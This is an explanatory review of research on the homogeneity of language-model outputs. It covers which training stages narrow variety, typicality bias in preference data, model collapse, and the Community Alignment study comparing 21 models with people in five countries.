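These figures partly support both sides of the dispute. Different people's answers to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.66, so most of the difference between 0.1 and 0.75 comes from sharing a prompt. But models are more alike than people. Of the 253 pairs of different models, 245 scored above the human figure, and the eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English. Asking a different model also gives more variety than asking the same model again.

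The evidence that each model repeats itself is stronger than the evidence that different models give similar answers. Davey and colleagues found within-model repetition with three embedding models and with a count of shared four-character strings, which needs no embeddings. Models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between models and people. They didn't repeat these checks for similarity between different models, so length could explain some of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657. They also tested no commercial models.

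Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. It was also one of the three languages the models were worst at translating into. In general, the better a model handled a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, compared with how alike people's answers were. If that pattern holds, better models for smaller languages may also give more uniform answers in them.

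In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) asked people to judge how similar stories were. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, along with stories users posted within 15 minutes of each other, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot.

When a model had written the first story and the other two came from a person and a different model, the judges chose the second model's story 91 percent of the time. Even when a person had written the first story, the judges chose a model's story over another person's 73 percent of the time, though in only 11 comparisons. Each model seems to write something close to the average of what people would write, while people differ from that average in their own ways.

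Other comparisons have found models' outputs more alike than people's. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that maths problems written by six models scored 41 to 112 percent higher on similarity than problems written by people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after accounting for differences in how the answers were structured.

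### One word at a time

Asking models for a single word and counting matching answers tests their similarity without embeddings or judges. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) began with 44 models in July 2026 and had expanded to 105 by October. Parikh gave each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each.

Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, hammer 95 percent for tools and rose 92 percent for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 percent of the total. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23 percent.

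The models still agreed without the one-word rule, with oak coming first in 95 percent of the replies. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the agreement either. Parikh calculated that the top answer would have averaged 12 percent instead of 63 if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text.

He then compared the models' answers in 20 categories with a survey from about 2004, in which American undergraduates listed examples of each category. He counted only each student's first answer. For trees, 31 percent of the students named oak first. The most common answer made up 36 percent of the students' answers and 69 percent of the models'. The difference was larger when he counted one vote per model, so that a model repeating itself couldn't inflate the figure. In 14 categories, the most common answer then got 75 percent of the models'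 votes and 34 percent of the students'.

This is better evidence of agreement between models than any of the embedding scores. The comparison with students isn't exact, because the students wrote lists and the models gave one answer. Agreement also depends a lot on the wording of the question. The models split between diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald when asked for a gemstone, but 88 percent answered diamond when asked for a precious stone.

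Models rarely give some answers that are common among people. Fourteen percent of the students named orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. When models don't give the most common answer, they also tend to agree on the next one. Of their condiment answers other than ketchup, 91 percent were mustard.

The models' answers varied more than people's in one category. When asked to name a country, 66 percent of the American students named the United States, while the models named it in only two of 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. This suggests that when models give a narrower range of answers than people do, those answers aren't necessarily more American.

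This kind of sameness also doesn't show whose views are missing, because what people say about oranges doesn't depend on their politics. Community Alignment, which compares models with people in five countries, examines sameness in values.

### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors say adds variety. The 61 percent of pairs above 0.8 comes from answers generated with min-p, and the figure without it was at least as high. The team concluded that developers needed to solve the problem in training.

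Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one method is not evidence that others fail. They add that min-p showed no advantage in variety even in its inventors' own human evaluations, according to a reanalysis of the scores by other researchers, including Schaeffer. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* softens the claim about training.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of the metaphor prompt, and all of them raised the embedding-based measures of variety. One of the best began by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

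The effective number of ideas rose less, from 3.3 to at most 4.0. That increase could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

Other researchers had less success. D K and Hatzel report that telling models what to avoid, or raising the temperature, did little to make their stories more varied. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44 percent of the answers were durian and another 34 percent were rambutan. So a prompt can steer models away from their usual answer without making their answers much more varied. If a company added the same instruction to every user's request, many users might get the same unusual answer.

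### Whether automatic judges recognise equally good answers

Variety is hard to preserve in training if the models that score answers score one of several equally good answers above the others. To test whether they do, Jiang and colleagues chose 15 answers to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. Most preference data sets have only a few judgements per item, too few to separate an answer that everyone finds average from one that some people love and others dislike.

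The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from reward models, scores from chat models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave each answer. All three correlated less with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. For GPT-4o as a judge, the correlation was 0.43 on all 750 answers and 0.28 without the 20% that had the most extreme ratings. For the probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation fell from 0.37 on all answers to 0.19 on the 123 that raters disagreed on most.

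Some of this drop is a statistical effect. Removing the best and worst answers leaves a narrower range of ratings, and correlations shrink when the range does. If $r$ is the original correlation and $u$ is the fraction of the spread that remains, an equally good judge would now score

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

For ratings that follow a bell curve, removing the most extreme fifth leaves about 66 percent of the spread. That would lower GPT-4o's correlation from 0.43 to 0.30, which is nearly all of the observed fall. Disagreement also narrows the spread. If half the raters give an answer a 1 and half give it a 5, its average is 3, so the averages of disputed answers bunch together in the middle. The results therefore don't show that judges get worse when people disagree.

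They do show that even the best judges' scores match people's ratings only loosely. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers slightly higher, training with a penalty as small as InstructGPT's can make a model much more likely to give that answer.

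## Which training stage produces the sameness: experiments on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Llama

Preference training may make models repeat themselves, if a slightly biased reward model can push a chat model towards one of several good answers. But models may also have picked up the answers they repeat earlier, from web text or from answers that other models wrote for their instruction tuning. Researchers can test these explanations on models whose developers release a copy, called a checkpoint, after every training stage. Many of the experiments use Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two such model families from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's base model Llama 3.1.

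These experiments mainly measure within-model repetition, which makes different models alike only if they settle on the same answers.

### How alike the answers are after each stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness begins in pretraining. They tested checkpoints of four models from after instruction tuning, after preference training, and after a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Each checkpoint answered the same 100 Infinity-Chat requests 50 times each. The table shows the average cosine similarity between a checkpoint's answers to the same request.

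| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The requests that drew the most uniform answers at one training stage also did so at the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. In the sample answers Fortier and colleagues print, all 12 checkpoints compare time to a river. The researchers conclude that similarity is already high after instruction tuning and rises only modestly afterwards.

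That describes Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. Preference training cut the average difference between answers (1 minus the score) by about 15 percent in the smaller Olmo model but by a third in both Tülu models. The smaller Tülu model's score of 0.706 is also not far above the 0.66 that Davey and colleagues measured between different people's answers, although they used different prompts.

The comparison leaves out base models, which rarely answer requests reliably. Instruction tuning could therefore have caused the high similarity that follows it, or could have brought out something the base model had already learned.

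### Adding one metaphor to the training data

To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 examples from LIMA, a small published set that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors to teach the format "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 covered the five test topics or used the images they expected the model to favour. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic.

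The model still most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. None of these images appeared in the added metaphors, so the model probably learned the associations in pretraining.

Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. They repeated this with images the model already used often, images it used rarely, and food images it had never used, such as "Time is a sandwich".

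| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later answers that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's most common image | 48 to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1 to 12% |
| A food image | 0% |

The model trained on the sandwich 14 times, once in each pass through the training set, but never repeated it. The researchers also tried adding several copies for the topic of time, and the model began to use the sandwich once there were five to seven.

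Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one, and that more varied instruction data may not solve the problem. Two of their results weaken this conclusion. Seven copies are less than 1 percent of this training set. Real instruction sets contain millions of examples, and if a few models wrote most of the answers, any image those models use often could easily appear more than seven times.

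The food metaphors also reduced the favourite image's share, even though the model never copied them. In the main experiment, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the average share fell from 39 to 32 percent. With all the parameters adjusted, it fell from 43 to 26 percent. For nostalgia, the photograph's share fell from 79 to 32 percent. One odd example seems to have made the favourite less common, which is a reason to test varied instruction data on a larger scale.

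### Base models addressed as assistants

A base model can complete a metaphor if the prompt begins one. When Fortier and colleagues used the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the three base models they tested gave fairly varied answers. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the answers more alike. These were the most common images with that opening:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
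|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This is the best evidence that pretraining contributes to similarity between models as well as repetition within each one. The models came from three organisations and had not gone through instruction tuning or preference training, yet all of them favoured a shadow as a metaphor for doubt and a bridge as a metaphor for language.

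But later training affects which comparison becomes the favourite. The Olmo base model's favourite comparison for time was a thief, while the sample answers from its trained versions all use a river. For Llama, the assistant prompt and the researchers' instruction tuning produced the same favourite on only two topics, time and doubt. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model learns several common associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

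The results from prompts with example metaphors support this. A river metaphor appeared in 82 percent of the completions about time when the prompt gave three well-known metaphors, but in only 27 percent when it gave three less conventional ones. Most of the other completions in the second case were spread over 26 other images.

Convergence in a base model does not necessarily come from human writing, since Olmo 3's pretraining included synthetic text. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included more text resembling an assistant's answers.

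The experiments cover five topics and small base models, and all the instruction tuning used one of those models. The researchers didn't analyse the pretraining text in detail. In a preliminary check, how often an image occurs in such text didn't by itself predict whether a model would favour it, much as Parikh found with single words. Web text probably supplies the associations, but nobody has shown why models favour one over the others.

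### Experiments that point to preference training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only from existing summaries. Another also went through reinforcement learning on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

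The version trained on human preferences wrote much less varied summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries did not generally reduce variety across posts, so the way training uses the reward seems to matter as well as the reward itself.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty in preference training, the variety of summaries for a single post fell further. According to the training formula, a larger penalty should instead preserve more of the starting model's variety. The mismatch may arise because real training doesn't reach the formula's ideal solution.

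The researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work badly on long answers. The training data may also explain the result. The Reddit summaries came with the posts, but an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers used to tune the instruction-following models. If those answers had already narrowed the models' output, preference training would have had less variety left to remove.

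Other evidence that preference training causes the sameness is weaker than it first appears. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) had 7-billion-parameter models simulate 150 people, each choosing a colour for each of 199 words twice. A real person's two choices for a word differ less than the choices of two different people, and the researchers scored each model on how strongly it showed this pattern.

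People scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that. Preference-trained models scored about half a point lower than comparable models without preference training. A second test asked about similarities between animals or between politicians. There, the estimated chance that the simulated people held more than one concept of the same thing was 8 percentage points lower for the preference-trained models.

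In four of the five pairs of models that Murthy and colleagues compared, the preferences came from other models. The only pair with human preferences was Llama 2 and its chat version, and they had to drop Llama 2 from both tests because it gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore provides some evidence about preference training, but almost none about human annotators.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better than models with further training at tasks that reward unpredictability, including random numbers, rock-paper-scissors and original writing. When asked for a random number, the further-trained models tended to choose 7. But comparing a base model with a finished one measures only the combined effect of all the later training stages.

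In some separate comparisons, preference training did reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. Shypula et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, report a milder effect, in which preference tuning made the form of answers less varied but preserved variety in their content.

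### A preference for familiar text

If preference training narrows answers, the annotators' taste may be part of the reason. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators therefore favour typical answers even when less typical ones are just as good. They call this typicality bias and write the reward for an answer $y$ as

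$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that a base model gives it, and $\epsilon$ is noise that doesn't depend on the answer. If $\alpha$ is above zero, a more predictable answer earns a higher reward. Putting this reward into the earlier solution for preference training gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

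When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. That leaves only the exponent $\gamma$, which is greater than 1 and so makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more predictable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42 to 47 percent when it was one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer in the pair.

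Using these estimates in the formula would greatly exaggerate the effect, because the researchers measured predictability as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of $T$ tokens, the exponent that matches these estimates is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. Suppose three equally good answers start with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the penalty is 0.02, as in InstructGPT.

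| How the estimate of 0.57 is applied | Exponent | Final share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole answer | 29.5 | Nearly 100% |
| Per token, answers of 20 tokens | 2.4 | 72% |
| Per token, answers of 100 tokens | 1.3 | 55% |

So the measured bias could noticeably reduce variety, but it doesn't by itself produce near-total repetition.

Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, which would give annotators a good reason to prefer it.

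The researchers checked four more preference data sets with five base models, this time without controlling for correctness. People comparing Reddit summaries preferred the more predictable one 52 to 56 percent of the time. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices and preferred the more predictable text 58 to 60 percent of the time. Replacing people with a model judge may therefore make this bias worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews other evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict. It also reports that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge, which suggests that a judge's preference for predictable text mostly comes from pretraining.

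Kirk and colleagues trained models on the same Reddit comparisons and found that their outputs became much less varied, even though the comparisons were only slightly biased towards predictable text. Either training greatly magnified this small bias, or something else caused much of the loss of variety.

### How far the two accounts agree

According to Zhang and colleagues' formula, preference training strengthens answers already common in the starting model. This is consistent with the claim that the answers a model gives most often originate in pretraining. Researchers still disagree about which stage causes most of the narrowing in outputs, and both sides have some evidence.

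Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by the large Tülu 3 model at each training stage, scoring variety as 100 percent minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4 percent, the instruction-tuned model 20.8 percent, and the preference-trained model 10.8 percent. Instruction tuning accounted for about 70 percent of the total fall, and preference training then roughly halved the remaining variety. A researcher who compared only the last two checkpoints would therefore miss most of the fall.

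A different prompt could still bring out the lost variety. When asked for five poems with the probability of each, the preference-trained model scored about 30 percent. Human raters confirmed that this method increased variety in poems, stories and jokes, but for jokes, most of the gain came from asking for five at once. On a scale where 4 means very different, jokes requested singly scored 1.83, a list of five scored 2.93, and a list with probabilities scored 3.01. Later training seems to change what a model produces by default more than what it can produce.

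How much each stage contributes to the sameness also depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model and then trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt from every checkpoint, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

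| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Final reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Both versions ended with about a third of the base model's variety but lost it at different stages. Think lost most of its variety before preference training. Instruct's instruction tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and raised variety from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's level, which later training then reduced. Instruction tuning can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that the direction depends on the model and the data.

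By the end of instruction tuning, Olmo 3 Instruct had already been through two rounds of learning from other models' answers, which also helps explain why its similarity scores were so high at that stage in Fortier's comparison.

Reinforcement learning alone reduced variety only slightly. Karouzos and colleagues tested six versions that went through reinforcement learning with automatic rewards but skipped instruction tuning and preference training. On average, these kept 93 percent of the base model's variety. A model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's, but it rated stories from Think and Instruct better than the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

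Some of the drop in variety was an improvement, because a base model's answers differ partly through mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 percent remained on one programming test. Answers to questions about values can't be checked for correctness in this way, and a narrower range is hardest to defend on such questions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety.

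The results can also depend on how variety is measured. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more alike in meaning. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, likewise found that instruction tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished answers.

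### Learning from other models' answers

The difference between Think and Instruct suggests that a narrow choice of teacher models reduces variety, but the two training sets also differed in other ways, such as Think's examples of long reasoning and Instruct's examples of software tool use. Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without the reasoning format, and this didn't restore variety, so they ruled out the format as the immediate cause. They present the link between training data and variety as a correlation. A stronger test would train copies of one base model on the same requests, with people writing the answers for one copy and a single model writing them for another.

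If two companies train on answers from the same model, their own models may both pick up its habits. Olmo 3 Instruct and the instruction-following models in Kirk and colleagues' study both learned partly from OpenAI models' answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also points to overlapping web data and cites Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), who found that when models train on one another's output, they can benefit by learning ideas missing from their own data but can also become more alike on shared tasks.

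Rare ideas may also disappear as models learn from earlier models' text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that models trained this way over several generations gradually lose the least common content in the original data. Chance alone can start this loss. If an idea appears in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the idea can't pass it on to later models.

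Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away the original data. When new model-written text joins the human text instead of replacing it, the collapse doesn't occur in their experiments. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a share $p$ of $N$ human texts contains an idea, and each new model writes $N$ texts that contain it at the rate the model saw, apart from chance. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds about $p(1-p)/N$ to the variance of the share, so the errors keep building up. If the batches accumulate, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/(k+1)$ of the pool, and the total variance after $n$ generations is about

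$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(k+1)^2} \;<\; 0.65\,\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

The total stays below this limit however many generations follow.

The calculation assumes that models reproduce ideas as often as they appeared in the training data, and chat models often don't. Suppose 60 percent of people's metaphors about time use a river, but 90 percent of a chat model's do. Mixing equal amounts of both in a training set raises the river's share from 60 to 75 percent, and the next model may exaggerate that share again. Keeping the human text slows this change but doesn't stop it.

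Model-written text has already entered sources that developers value because people wrote them. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that more than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained a significant amount of model-written text. The researchers set their detectors to flag 1 percent of articles written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms explain only a small part of the estimate. The estimate covers only new articles, which are a small fraction of the encyclopedia.

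### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot suggests that hiring people doesn't guarantee human answers either. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30 percent used a language model when the instructions didn't mention language models. The rate fell by about half when they asked workers not to use one and blocked copy and paste.

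The summaries written with a model's help were good but unusually alike. If a developer uses such answers for instruction tuning, training data labeled as human writing will contain a model's habits, and hiring workers from more varied backgrounds would only partly help. The estimates date from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots, and they cover a writing task. In preference training, workers mostly choose between answers, and a detector for model-written text can't show whether they asked a chatbot which one to choose.

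## Community Alignment: 15,000 people in five countries compared with 21 models

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. If all of those answers take the same view, a churchgoer and an atheist may choose the same one, and the data will wrongly suggest that they agree. Similarity among models' answers could therefore hide people's views even if the panel of annotators is perfectly representative.

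*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 models. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which also released a large dataset of human preferences called Community Alignment. Two earlier projects, GlobalOpinionQA and PRISM, had compared models with people in many countries.

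### Which countries' answers a model matched

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model with a method similar to OpinionQA's, but compared its answers with those of people in each country.

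The model's answers most closely matched the opinions of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its training text was mostly English, and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. But the amount of preference training made no strong difference to whose opinions the model matched. This surprised the researchers and is some evidence against the annotators being the cause.

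On some questions, the model's answers were far more one-sided than any country's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31 percent of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 74 percent of the time when told to answer as a Russian would. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers weren't closest to those of people who speak that language.

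A model's opinions don't necessarily match those of the country where it was built. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares countries' opinions with those of DeepSeek-R1, which was built by a Chinese company, and China is among the six countries the model matched worst. The countries it matched best had similar opinions to one another. The paper concludes that the model captures an average view across countries, which would favour any country whose opinions are close to that average.

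### How the choice of people changes the preferred model

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used conversations instead of survey questions. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to chat with 21 models in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated them from 1 to 100. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the person's values or a controversial topic. The participants included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole was more White, Western and educated than the world's population.

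The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among people from Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and worse in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the top model varied considerably even between random samples of 100 participants.

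Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues then simulated what happens when only some people choose the model. They drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest and checked how others had rated it. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by a representative 100. When 100 white people chose, average ratings across the population were higher than with a representative 100, but non-white people were worse off.

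No model satisfied a majority. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared, usually beside three others, it was people's first choice 45 percent of the time. Picking at random among four models would give 25 percent.

These results are good evidence that how participants are recruited affects which model ranks highest. But the participants were choosing among the 21 models' default answers. If those answers all favor the same views, recruiting a better sample can't show who would have preferred something else.

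### Two dimensions of values

To check for such a lean, Zhang and colleagues sorted answers by the values they express, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as greater reliance on reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

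These two dimensions seemed to separate people's preferences best in a first study, in which about 200 people in each country judged chatbot answers and wrote some of their own. The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race.

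The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or a conversation with one's mother. Each person saw 20 requests, each with four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. About 42 of the 60 requests used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

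A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score. In every country, people were spread widely around the middle. The five countries looked much alike, though Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries on questions about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues think the countries looked alike because national politics rarely affects what people want from requests such as travel tips.

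The 21 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, answered the same requests 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. Where researchers had labelled answers by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them 80 to 84 percent of the time on the secular-rational dimension and 88 to 91 percent on the self-expressive one.

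In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive quadrant. Scores in French, Italian and Portuguese mostly fell there too, with more spread, but in Hindi some models' scores shifted toward traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to an essay on Wikipedia praised the site's inclusivity and civic value, while its Hindi introduction emphasized that the site is free and saves time.

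Answers can express the same values without sharing the wording or images that Infinity-Chat measured.

### What the 41 percent measures

The paper's main result is that the models' English answers match only 41 percent of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The survey doesn't support the conclusion that models fail the other 59 percent.

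People often preferred the default answer. Americans picked it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53 percent, the French 51 percent, Brazilians 45 percent and Indians 35 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The main analysis reasonably leaves these choices out, because the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two such answers to choose from and only one at the opposite end. But the 41 percent figure therefore covers only the cases where people chose something other than the default. With the default answers included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

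Leaving out those choices also means that each score is based on very few answers. A person saw about 14 requests that used the two dimensions, or roughly seven for each. If an American chose the default answer for 61 percent of them, only about three choices per dimension remain.

With so few choices, people would look very different from one another even if their values had no influence at all. Suppose someone picks at random among the three curated answers, three times on each dimension. Of the 27 equally likely results on one dimension, 17 give an average of 0.5 or more. If the models' lowest scores were exactly 0.5, the share of such people counted as matching the models would be

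$$\left(\frac{17}{27}\right)^2 \approx 0.40$$

The calculation comes close to 41 percent partly by luck, because the models' real minimum scores need not be 0.5. It still shows that the wide spread of human scores is weak evidence of lasting differences between people. Chance barely affects a model's score, because the score is averaged over all the requests.

The evidence about the models is stronger because it doesn't depend on the survey scores. Preference data sets usually show annotators at most four answers, so Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four answers that one model had written separately. They report that 60 to 80 percent of these sets have no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer, which is slightly worse than that range implies, and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one.

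### Why missing answers hide preferences

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang and colleagues imagine one group of users who want a reply that draws on their faith and another who want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If all four answers are secular, someone who wanted a religious reply has to choose on other grounds, perhaps length or warmth. That choice then enters the data as a preference for a secular answer.

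Hiring more annotators doesn't help if the answers they compare all leave out the same view. A reward model learns only from comparisons of those answers, so if none of the answers is religious, the data doesn't directly determine the reward for a religious reply. A thousand more judgements would make the ranking of the secular answers more precise, but the model could score a religious reply only by extrapolating from features that reply shares with the secular answers.

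Showing more answers helps only slowly. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance that a set of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A 15 percent chance with four answers means $p$ is about 4 percent. To reach a 60 percent chance, an annotator would have to read about 23 answers to every request, and more if some requests hardly ever produce a traditional answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random, but the new words can express the same values.

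### Asking for four different answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model write all four answers together. They begin the prompt with "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and don't name any of the values they measured. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 percent.

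For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began with "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested discussing the unfinished task, another recommended just starting for five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

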